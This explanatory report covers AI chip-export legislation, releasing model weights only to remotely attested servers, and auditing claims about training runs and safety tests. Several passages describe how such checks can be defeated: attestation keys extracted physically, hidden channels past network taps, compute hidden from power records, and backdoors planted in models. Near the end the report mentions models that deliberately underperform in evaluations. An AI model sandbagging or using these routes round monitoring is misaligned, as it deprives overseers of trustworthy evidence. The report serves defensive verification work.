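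The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill. The Senate's version included it in November, along with two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment, but the White House hadn't endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering the proposals on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety campaign group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%.

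Another bill would pay people to report smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Their reports could reveal smuggling before any chip misses a location check, for example if a warehouse worker notices boxes leaving for China.

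### Manufacturers' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this, and Foster says the representatives never put it in writing. The H100 demonstration and NVIDIA's own software make it hard to believe that tracking is outright infeasible, although running a reliable system across many countries is harder than running a demonstration.

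Companies also fear that the checks would make chips less secure. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. There is some precedent for this concern. CNAS points to the US government's Clipper chip, which had a deliberate back door for officials and serious security flaws. But a timed reply can use a signing function that the chip already has, and it reveals only a rough location. Monitoring software that runs constantly and collects more data gives attackers more to exploit, so sellers should ask for no more than the check needs.

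Another worry is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But buyers in China face US restrictions and pressure from Beijing to use Chinese chips, so those sales are weak evidence of how a Norwegian operator would react to a location check. The operator might even welcome the check if it meant faster deliveries.

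Customers' most serious objection is likely to be to remote disabling, since they may not want a foreign company, or the government behind it, to be able to shut down their data centres. NVIDIA told CNBC that its monitoring software has no "kill switch", according to a report carried by Vietnam Star. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a kill switch, which leaves manufacturers free to install one.

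Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence to operate before connecting. The current bill avoids this kind of control. The chip's operator would depend on whoever signs the licences, and a political dispute or a stolen signing key could stop chips it had paid for. The operator could ask for a long notice period and an independent custodian for the signing key, but a longer notice period would also let smugglers keep computing for that much longer.

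## Releasing model weights to attested hardware

The hypothetical operator also wants to run a developer's closed model on its own machines. The developer could send the weights encrypted and release the key only to a server that passes remote attestation. It could instead have the operator sign a licence and then send the files, but Meta did something close to that with its first LLaMA model and lost control of the weights within days.

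### Release on a signed form

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 under a noncommercial research licence and granted access case by case. Academics, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could apply. Meta's stated aim was to help researchers who lacked the computing power to study such models (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive that the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, within days (U.S. Senate, 2023). Fortune (2023) traced the leak to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and noted that anyone could download the model, tamper with it and use it as they liked. Meta said it would keep sharing its research.

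The forms recorded who had promised what, but they couldn't stop anyone from copying a file. If every recipient gets an identical file, nobody can tell from a leaked copy who leaked it.

The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. Even strict vetting can leave a substantial chance of a leak when there are many recipients. Suppose a developer approves 500 people and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, on purpose or through a hacked laptop. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. Vetting that cut each person's risk to 0.1% would still leave a 39% chance. The operator is one customer, but every administrator who could read the files would count as a recipient.

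After a leak, the developer can also no longer rely on its safeguards. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that once others hold the weights, the provider's protections "are no longer universally enforceable".

The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model only on Meta's own servers or in a restricted environment. Encrypted release is a similar compromise, except that the customer supplies the servers. It would have frustrated many of the researchers who used LLaMA, because they wanted to examine the model's internals with their own tools. The operator loses much less because it only wants to serve the model to tenants.

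### What the developer and the operator prepare

The developer first encrypts the weights, so that it can send the file over any network, and keeps the key.

Next, the developer builds a software image, a package containing the operating system, the program that runs the model and their settings. The image will run in an isolated virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer inside a trusted execution environment. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer signs this image and writes a key-release policy listing the acceptable software measurements, firmware and chip settings. The operator of the physical server installs the firmware, assigns AI chips to the virtual machine and turns on their confidential-computing mode.

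Encryption does not protect the weights if the approved software image has a function for exporting them, because the server will pass attestation and the operator can then use that function. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built an image to guard against this for TDX, Intel's technology for isolated virtual machines. They removed the interactive console and the cloud company's management software, and disabled features that could write the machine's memory to disk. The developer should have someone outside the team that wrote the image check it for any remaining way to get the weights out.

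The parties also have to decide where to keep the key. In NVIDIA's design, the developer loads it into a key-management service on the operator's premises. The model can then restart even if the internet connection is down, but the key that protects the weights is in a building the operator controls. The developer could instead run the key service itself, split the key among custodians, or keep NVIDIA's arrangement and require the key service to pass remote attestation too.

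NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also requires the system to log each attestation and key release without recording the weights, the keys or anything users type. Such a log lets the developer see which server received a key and when, while preserving tenants' privacy.

The Weight Custody Manifest, made by OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, appeared in September 2026 and puts the agreed terms in a standard file. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's platform chief, explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the manifest identifies the exact weights and lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. Both the model's builder and the custodian that runs the key service sign it. The specification is open, so a developer could adopt it without buying OPAQUE's products, but it hasn't reached version 1.0 and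 may still change.

### Who does what in the check

Birkholz and colleagues give standard names to the parties in a remote attestation. Their "relying party" is whoever acts on the result, here the key broker.

| Role | Task | In the operator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The server, with its processor and AI chips |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware can sign evidence securely | Makers of the processor and AI chips |
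| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | Chip makers for firmware, developer for its image |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those measurements | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The key broker |
| Owners of the verifier and relying party | Set the rules that each applies | The developer |

The operator supplies the attester but none of the rules. It should still read the rules before signing the contract, because they determine whether its servers will start.

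Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the broker, which passes it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server first gets a signed result from the verifier, then shows it to the broker. An operator running models from five developers could show the same passport to all five without revealing its firmware details to them. But a passport can go out of date while it still looks valid, so every broker would have to set a maximum age. For something as valuable as a model key, a new background check at each launch seems worth the extra trouble.

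### From challenge to key

Suppose the developer has approved an image for one of the operator's servers, which has eight H100s. Under the manifest, a launch would go like this:

1. The operator starts the isolated machine from the developer's image. The hardware measures the software and its start-up settings as they load.
2. The isolated machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the broker for a challenge. The broker replies with a nonce that it will accept only once.
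3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and the temporary public key. The AI chips supply signed reports of their own if the policy asks for them, as it should here.
4. The broker traces the certificates back to the manufacturers, checks that nobody has revoked them, and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent. It then compares the measurement with the approved list.
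5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key. This is called sealing, because only the machine with the matching private key can open the result.
6. The isolated machine opens the model key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts taking requests.

If the broker didn't seal the key, the operator could easily get it onto a doctored machine by forwarding the broker's challenge to an unmodified machine and passing back its genuine response. Sealing prevents this because the broker seals the key to the unmodified machine, so the doctored one can't open it. The operator can't substitute a different public key either, because that would invalidate the report's signature.

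A server with eight AI chips produces up to nine reports, one from the processor and one from each chip. Birkholz and colleagues call such a server a composite device, whose trustworthiness depends on all its parts. The broker also has to confirm that the nine parts belong to the same machine, because genuine chips in one rack don't show that a processor in another can be trusted. Standards for this are still in progress, according to *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a draft that one inventor submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

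NVIDIA requires the whole process to fail closed, meaning the broker withholds the key if any evidence is missing or doesn't match. The operator can expect some launches to fail for routine reasons, such as a firmware update that nobody added to the list.

### One approved launch and one refused

On Monday the operator starts a server with the developer's image exactly as supplied. On Tuesday an engineer adds a small tool that records memory use and restarts the server. The measurements here are invented and shortened.

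| Check | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Fresh | Fresh |
| Certificates | Valid, none revoked | Valid, none revoked |
| Firmware and chip settings | On the list | On the list |
| Software measurement | 7c41…, on the list | e09b…, not on the list |
| Result | Broker seals the key to the machine | Broker sends no key |

Siddique ran a software version of this comparison. His broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and withheld it for the altered one, with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

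The broker can't tell whether the engineer's tool was harmless or copied the weights out of memory, because a hash shows only that something changed. Giving the new software the old name wouldn't help the engineer. Li and colleagues tested a modified program that still reported its old name, and their check rejected it because the measurement had changed.

Security updates cause the same refusal, so the developer has to build the updated image and add its measurement to the list before the operator installs it. The developer should also remove the old measurement soon afterwards, or the operator could restart the old version and exploit the flaw that the update fixed.

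The operator might try to supply its own manifest with a longer list of approved software. The signatures on it would be valid, but they would be the operator's own. To prevent this, the broker records the manifest it has agreed to enforce and ignores any other.

### What has been tested so far

OPAQUE publishes 91 test cases with the manifest. They cover its signatures, the decision to release a key, control of the key while the model runs, and models derived from the original. Siddique reports that the reference software passed them all, and calls this a self-test, not independent certification. The cases use made-up evidence and leave out the cryptographic check of AI chips. They show that the software makes the right decision when given particular evidence, but not that a dishonest operator would be unable to produce that evidence.

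Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that OPAQUE also ran the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and, separately, AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. This is better evidence, though it comes from OPAQUE, the maker. The public demonstration doesn't reproduce the hardware test, because it runs the broker and the model's side in a single ordinary program with a placeholder key. Before relying on the manifest, the developer should ask for a test on one of the operator's own eight-chip servers, including launches that should fail.

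Li and colleagues provide evidence from outside both companies. Their system runs on Intel hardware in a commercial cloud and follows the same principle as the manifest, which they didn't test. The secret was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model for one task. Three normal launches passed, and two failed before the owner released the key, one with an altered program and one with altered start-up settings. The trial was small and used a model of only 0.6 billion parameters and no AI chips.

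The same researchers found that their cloud company's servers reported their security version as "OutOfDate". A strict policy would have refused every launch, so they made an explicit exception and kept the other checks. The developer could easily face the same problem, and would be under pressure to make the same exception if a paying customer were waiting. If it does, the policy should record which update is missing and give the exception an end date, or the exception will probably become permanent.

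Li and colleagues also tested what happens if someone swaps a file after the software has checked it. A program that checks a file and then opens it again can load a different one. Their software loads the copy it has just checked from memory, so a later swap has no effect. A read-only image would also prevent this problem.

### The cost in speed

The available figures for large models come from the chip vendor, NVIDIA, which ran a 397-billion-parameter model on its B300 chips with and without confidential computing. Across 14 combinations of workload and number of simultaneous requests, confidential computing reduced the amount of text produced per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of about 3.9%. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of the unprotected speed, which is close to the best results and well above the worst.

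NVIDIA didn't test H100s in this comparison, but if the operator's H100s behaved the same way, the operator would need about four extra servers per hundred to make up the average loss, or eight to make up the worst. NVIDIA describes encrypted links among up to eight chips for its newer B200 and B300 servers, so the operator should find out what its older servers protect before it runs a model that needs more than one chip.

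Li and colleagues report that their service took 0.94% longer than direct use of the model. Both versions ran inside the same isolated machine, so this figure includes the time added by their software but not the time added by isolation.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

A tenant could still generate fraudulent emails on a server that passes every check, because the attestation covers the machine and its software but not the tenant's purpose.

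The developer can partly address this by building a filter into the image that refuses certain requests, or a limit on the number of answers per day. The operator can't remove either one without changing the measurement and losing the key. Meta had no such option once people were running LLaMA however they chose. But a filter checks only the text it receives, not the tenant's identity. If the log leaves out what users type, as NVIDIA requires, the developer might learn that the filter refused 300 requests in a day but not what they were, and would have to ask the operator to investigate.

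A tenant can also learn a good deal about the model from its answers, and can train an imitation with enough of them. Das argues that attestation can't prevent this because it verifies an environment when the work begins and doesn't control which information leaves it afterward. He proposes a gate that checks every release of sensitive internal data, such as the model's detailed probabilities for each word. The proposal is one person's work in progress, and he accepts that it wouldn't stop anyone from learning from ordinary answers. The developer can only protect those with usage limits and contract terms.

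Attestation also doesn't show how the model behaves. In an experiment that Help Net Security describes, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a back door in a published model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and one rented graphics chip. The altered model leaked a project's passwords and keys when its input contained a particular trigger. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu also planted a back door in a model, by changing about 0.02% of its parameters.

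A signed hash would reveal such a change only if someone made it after the developer signed the weights. The operator has more reason than a user of open weights to worry about a back door added before signing, because it can't examine the encrypted model. It has to rely on the developer, or on an outside evaluator whose test results are tied to the same weights. It can also keep the model away from its passwords and internal systems.

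### When someone steals the signing key

As with any remote attestation, someone who extracts a server's signing key can forge its reports. They could put their own temporary public key in a forged report and receive the model key in a form they can decrypt.

NVIDIA says it builds the signing key into each AI chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host system. That should prevent a remote hacker from stealing the key. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the factory also needs protection, particularly if the manufacturer generates keys outside the chips and then copies them over.

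Physical attacks are a more serious problem. TEE.fail, an attack published by academic researchers in October 2025, extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors and other secret keys from isolated machines on AMD processors. The researchers also showed that forged Intel reports could undermine the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix. OPAQUE doesn't claim that the manifest solves the problem.

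The operator has the physical access that the chip makers exclude from their threat models. Its staff can open a server at night, and they need to compromise only one of its 100 servers because every server decrypts the same weights.

If the broker accepts only the operator's listed servers, rivals can't use a key extracted from their own servers. The list wouldn't stop the operator's staff, so the developer would also want cameras, tamper-evident seals and unannounced inspections at both sites.

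Attested release is therefore a reasonable way to protect a commercially valuable model from curious administrators and outside hackers when the operator has a reputation to lose. It protects poorly against an owner willing to attack the hardware, so a developer whose model would be dangerous in anyone's hands should keep it on its own servers.

### Expiry and revocation

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. A server that never restarts could then keep its key indefinitely, even if the developer ended the contract the following day. Under the manifest, the isolated machine must therefore renew its authorisation on a set schedule. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

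The developer can withdraw permission at several levels.

| What is withdrawn | Likely reason | Who can no longer get a key |
|---|---|---|
| One software measurement | A flaw in the approved image | Any server running that image |
| One server's approval | Signs of tampering, or a missing server | That server |
| The operator's authorisation | Breach of contract | All of the operator's servers |
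| A hardware certificate | A stolen signing key | Any server, or thief, using that certificate |

The chip's manufacturer normally has to make the last of these withdrawals, and can do so only after someone discovers the theft. A thief needs to use a stolen signing key only once before the withdrawal to obtain the model.

The length of an authorisation involves the same trade-off as the length of an expiring chip licence. If a 24-hour authorisation renews every eight hours, honest servers can keep running for at least 16 hours after the broker fails, but a withdrawal also takes 16 to 24 hours to stop a running server.

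The isolated machine also needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own. The developer could instead count answers and require a renewal after every million. Das points out that someone may be able to reset the count by restoring an earlier copy of the machine, so the count has to be stored where the operator can't reset it.

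Siddique cautions that a program can mark a key as deleted without proving that it has gone from memory. A developer that wants to rely on wiping the key should test it on the server and serving software it will actually use.

These measures work well while the weights remain encrypted. An operator that keeps the encrypted file after its contract ends cannot use it once the broker stops sending keys and the servers have wiped the ones they had. But if somebody kept a copy of the model key, revocation does nothing, because the old key still opens the old file. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key would protect only the new file.

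Shorter renewal periods don't help much against copying. A one-terabyte model takes a little over 13 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit connection, so even an hourly renewal would usually come too late. Revocation can't disable a plaintext copy, because it runs without a key from the broker. The developer could still cut off the operator's servers, and could sue if it can show where the copy came from.

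## Verifying claims about training runs and safety tests

Suppose one of the operator's tenants has rented 100 H100s for a month to train a language model, and the chip seller will send more chips only if three claims about that model are true:

- the training run took fewer than 10²³ operations;
- the training data included nothing from a list of documents about weapons design;
- the finished model passed a named safety test.

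An inspector can't confirm any of these by visiting the site, and billing data show only how much computing the tenant paid for.

The tenant declares that it trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this run would take 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations. At a third of full speed, 100 H100s would need just under 30 days for that, so the declaration is believable. The seller still needs evidence that the tenant trained this model and not another one.

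### Running the test inside protected hardware

The claim about the safety test is the easiest of the three to verify, because an evaluator can run the test in a day under controlled conditions. The difficulty is that the tenant doesn't want to give the evaluator its weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to give the tenant the test questions, because the tenant could train the model on them.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, avoid this by having both parties send their files to a trusted execution environment. In the tenant's case, it would work like this:

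1. The evaluator and the seller agree on the test program and the questions.
2. An isolated machine starts from published software, creates a new pair of keys, and attests to its software and its public key.
3. The tenant checks this attestation, then encrypts its weights for that machine. The evaluator does the same with the test program and questions.
4. The machine hashes everything it received and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which faulty or malicious code can't alter the record.
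5. The machine signs a statement that links the hashes of the weights, program and questions to a single score, and publishes it in a public log.

The prototype ran on Amazon's version of this technology, which uses ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, after compressing it to fit in memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an AI chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the AI chip. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the cost of using an ordinary processor without the protection. A test with 500 questions and 200-token answers would still cost only about $6, but it would take 15 hours.

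AI chips with built-in isolation should be much faster. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the encrypted link to such a chip adds less than 7% overhead for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. NVIDIA's newer servers have encrypted links, also described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), that ease the problem Schnabl and colleagues expected with models too large for one protected chip. Overhead is therefore no longer a good reason to accept an unsigned test result.

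Random variation in test scores is a bigger problem. The same compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on a general knowledge test in three set-ups, mainly because language models generate text partly at random. With a pass mark of 50%, it would have passed twice and failed once. A tenant could repeat the test until the model passed and show the seller only the best result, so the contract should fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

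The result also depends on trusting the hardware maker and on nobody having extracted the machine's signing key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several makers. An attacker would then have to break all of them to forge matching results, though breaking any one would be enough to steal the weights or the questions.

### Committing to a training run and recomputing parts of it

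The tenant could also train the whole model inside a trusted execution environment, but *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that this is often impractical when only the central processor has such protection. The paper proposes running the heavy computation on unprotected AI chips and having the protected processor recompute random parts of it.

Recomputation works because training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data and adjust the weights slightly. Anyone who has the earlier weights, the same data and the same settings can repeat a few steps and should get almost the same result. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as a way to show who had trained a model, and called it proof-of-learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied it to checking compliance with rules on large training runs.

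For the tenant's run, the procedure would be:

1. Before training, the tenant fixes the data, its order and all the settings, and sends the auditor a hash of them.
2. During training, the tenant regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other information needed to continue. It sends the auditor a hash of each one. This hash is a commitment, because the tenant can't change the checkpoint later without changing the hash.
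3. When the run is over, the auditor picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. The tenant hands over the starting checkpoint and the data for each of those segments, and the auditor compares them with the hashes.
5. The auditor reruns the segments and compares the results with the checkpoints that the tenant committed to.
6. The auditor uses the hashes to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends with the model the tenant is presenting.

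Without the last step, the tenant could commit to an honest run and then present a different model. The auditor also has to check the beginning of the run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains on private data first and on the declared data afterwards. A run should start from random weights, but a dishonest tenant can choose weights that only look random. To prevent this, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset (*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023). Changing one character of the data would completely change the order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

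### What the recomputation experiments found

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They reran ten segments of 50 steps from each training run. The system caught every run in which the trainer had tampered with the updates or corrupted some of the training data. It was less reliable when the trainer had skipped part of the training and made up the records for it. When 10% of the run was made up, 31% to 47% of such runs passed, depending on the network. At 30%, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50%, none did. The system rejected 4.4% of honest runs on one kind of network and none on the other two.

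Rerunning the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The whole check still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, because the auditor also trained a reference model to look for statistical anomalies. That statistical check added almost nothing, since recomputation alone did equally well on two of the networks and slightly better on the third. But the auditor couldn't leave out the reference model, because it also used that training run to decide how closely a rerun had to match.

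Reruns may not match exactly because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the auditor should allow for slightly more than this rounding error, but far less than the difference between two separate runs. When Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance too high, one segment passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

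Newer software can avoid the problem by fixing the order of the arithmetic. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Gensyn's *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run in which anyone can repeat any step exactly on one ordinary machine, so many auditors can share the work. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional reruns with quick records of how the model behaves during training. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and report little extra work for the trainer. These models are much closer in size to the tenant's than the ones in SciCheck.

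Choi and colleagues describe a check that takes less computation and that an auditor can apply to every segment. A language model does unusually well on text it has just seen, so a checkpoint should fit the latest batch of data better than other text. Testing 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the computation used in training. The method worked on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published models with up to 1 billion. It could show that a trainer had skipped some of the declared data, but not that the trainer had added other data, because the auditor wouldn't know which texts to test. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a common stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows in advance what data those attempts will produce.

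None of these results shows that recomputation can catch a skilled forger. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test records forged specifically to survive a rerun. The unsolved problems listed in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) include guarding against false proofs that take little compute to produce and making the method practical for the largest models.

### How many segments to check

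If a share *p* of the segments is false and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% false and 300 checks, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of missing them all with 100 checks | With 300 checks | With 1,000 checks | With 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Almost zero | Almost zero | Almost zero |
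| 1% | 37% | 4.9% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a cheat, the auditor needs to check a number of samples equal to about three divided by the share that are false. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that this number doesn't grow with the amount of computing the auditor monitors.

The storage and computing time needed for those checks depend on how many segments the tenant divides the run into. Each checkpoint of its model takes up about 100 gigabytes. With 10,000 segments, the tenant has to store about a petabyte (a million gigabytes), but 300 checks repeat only 3% of the training, which would take about 11 days on one eight-chip server. With 1,000 segments, the tenant stores a tenth as much, but 300 checks repeat 30% of the training, which would take about 110 days on the same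 server.

Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by choosing which segments to check after each pass through the data, then deleting the others. But they fixed the total number of checks, so a tenant that had already seen all of them could fake the rest of the run without being caught. They suggest giving each segment the same independent chance of being checked, so that a tenant can't use earlier choices to predict later ones.

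The 5% figure also assumes that the auditor recognises every false segment it checks. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of missing the cheat rises to 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. Even if an honest segment fails its check only once in 1,000 times, 300 checks produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Exact replay should nearly eliminate both kinds of error.

Missing 1% of the segments hardly matters for the computing limit, because the tenant's declared run is 16% below 10²³ operations. It matters much more for the data, because 1% of 2 trillion tokens is 20 billion, more than twice what Choi and colleagues used to train their whole GPT-2 model. If the tenant put the weapons documents into one of 10,000 segments, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding them.

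The auditor should therefore also search the entire declared dataset for the forbidden documents, which takes far less compute than training on it. This search will catch a careless tenant, but a dishonest one would leave the documents out of the declaration. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) adds that a trainer can replace some data in its records with other data that changes the weights in almost the same way. Exact replay, with the data order fixed in advance, should make this substitution much harder.

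Even a modest chance of detection can deter a tenant with something to lose, though a shell company might escape the penalty altogether. Cankaya relies on the principle that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the gain. At a 95% chance of detection, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain. If 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks give a 26% chance of detection, and the penalty has to be almost four times the gain.

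### Recording traffic for later challenges

Recomputation covers only the runs that the tenant declares. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wants to record everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. The proposal is for agreements between rival states, but the steps would be the same for the operator:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on every cable between the servers and the outside world. They hash it without interpreting it and send the hashes to the verifier.
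2. The operator gets the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the taps aren't leaking anything else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. At any later time, the verifier can pick hashes at random. The operator then has to load the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
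5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the job and look for breaches of the rules. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have a set of computers there that they trust, and a verdict leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different result, the cause could be a lie or a technical fault, so the parties need an agreed way to investigate.

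Nobody has built the whole system, so nobody has measured its error rate, but some parts exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 devices to copy and record its network traffic, and Cankaya has exactly reproduced the arithmetic of a model with 4 billion parameters. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed a gateway that removes messages hidden in the timing or format of the traffic (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

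Cankaya wants the full system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, though these are targets rather than estimates. If H100s cost $25,000 each, the operator's 800 chips would cost $20 million, so the system would have to cost less than $2 million, and ideally less than $200,000.

Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model while exchanging little with the outside except questions, answers and files. Chips training a model together exchange far more data, so either all of them have to be inside the same monitored group or the taps have to handle much faster links. The tenant's 100 chips would fit in one group at one site. A run across both of the operator's sites would be harder to monitor.

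A dishonest operator might try to bypass the taps by sending signals through power cables or by radio. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second but can't eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out the weights of the tenant's model would take about three and a half years. But the same channel could carry roughly 60 tokens of text a second, more than enough to secretly use a model that is already inside.

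### Computing that nobody declared

All three methods rely on the tenant not doing undeclared computing elsewhere. The tenant could let the auditor check an honest run on the operator's chips while training on the weapons documents in a data centre the seller doesn't know about. The auditor's checks would all succeed, and the evidence about the honest run would be true. The seller can conclude that this model came from this run, but not that the tenant trained nothing else.

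Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into accounting for all the computing at known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones. Power meters by themselves can help only a little with the first part. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from NVIDIA's older A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power record can't rule out. In the worst case, this amount was 1.16 times the declared capacity of the machines, so the record ruled out almost nothing. They also found a way of scheduling jobs that hides at least 41% of capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the limit on hidden computing fell to 5.9%. If H100s behaved similarly, the tenant could hide about 41 chips' worth of work among its 100 with that scheduling method, and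 up to about six chips' worth under the strictest conditions.

Cankaya suggests an additional check in which the verifier fills all the spare memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that had overwritten the data with a secret job couldn't return them in time. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

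A total limit also has to cover work that the tenant splits up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a single customer can break a large job into smaller, harmless-looking ones. The tenant could train for 8 × 10²² operations, declare the run finished, and start a second run of the same size from the resulting weights. Each run would be within the limit, but the final model would have taken 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The seller should apply the limit to all the computation that went into the model since its random starting weights.

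Neither the seller nor the operator can search the world for hidden data centres. Finding them takes chip registries, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and even those may miss a site as small as 100 chips.

### What a passed test leaves unknown

If a model answers 500 test questions without a single unsafe response, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it responds unsafely to fewer than 0.6% of similar questions. At a million similar questions a day, that still allows up to 6,000 unsafe responses a day. Users will ask questions that aren't similar to the test, and attackers will look for ones the evaluator didn't think of.

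A model can also behave differently during a test than it does in use. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, which could make a dangerous ability seem absent. A back door like the one ProjectDiscovery planted will stay hidden unless a test question contains its trigger. In both cases the signed statement would be accurate, because the model did get that score.

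Fine-tuning a model after the test changes the hash of its weights, so the old statement no longer applies. If users reach the model through Schnabl and colleagues' system, the isolated machine compares the hashes at startup and stops if they differ. Otherwise, each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested weights. But someone who runs a fine-tuned copy elsewhere can advertise the old test result, and users who don't ask for the signed statement won't notice.

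A changed hash can't be used to distinguish a tenant who has improved the model's Norwegian from one who has removed its safeguards. The only way to find out is to retest the model after every change, which is practical for a test that costs $6 but not for one that takes experts several weeks.

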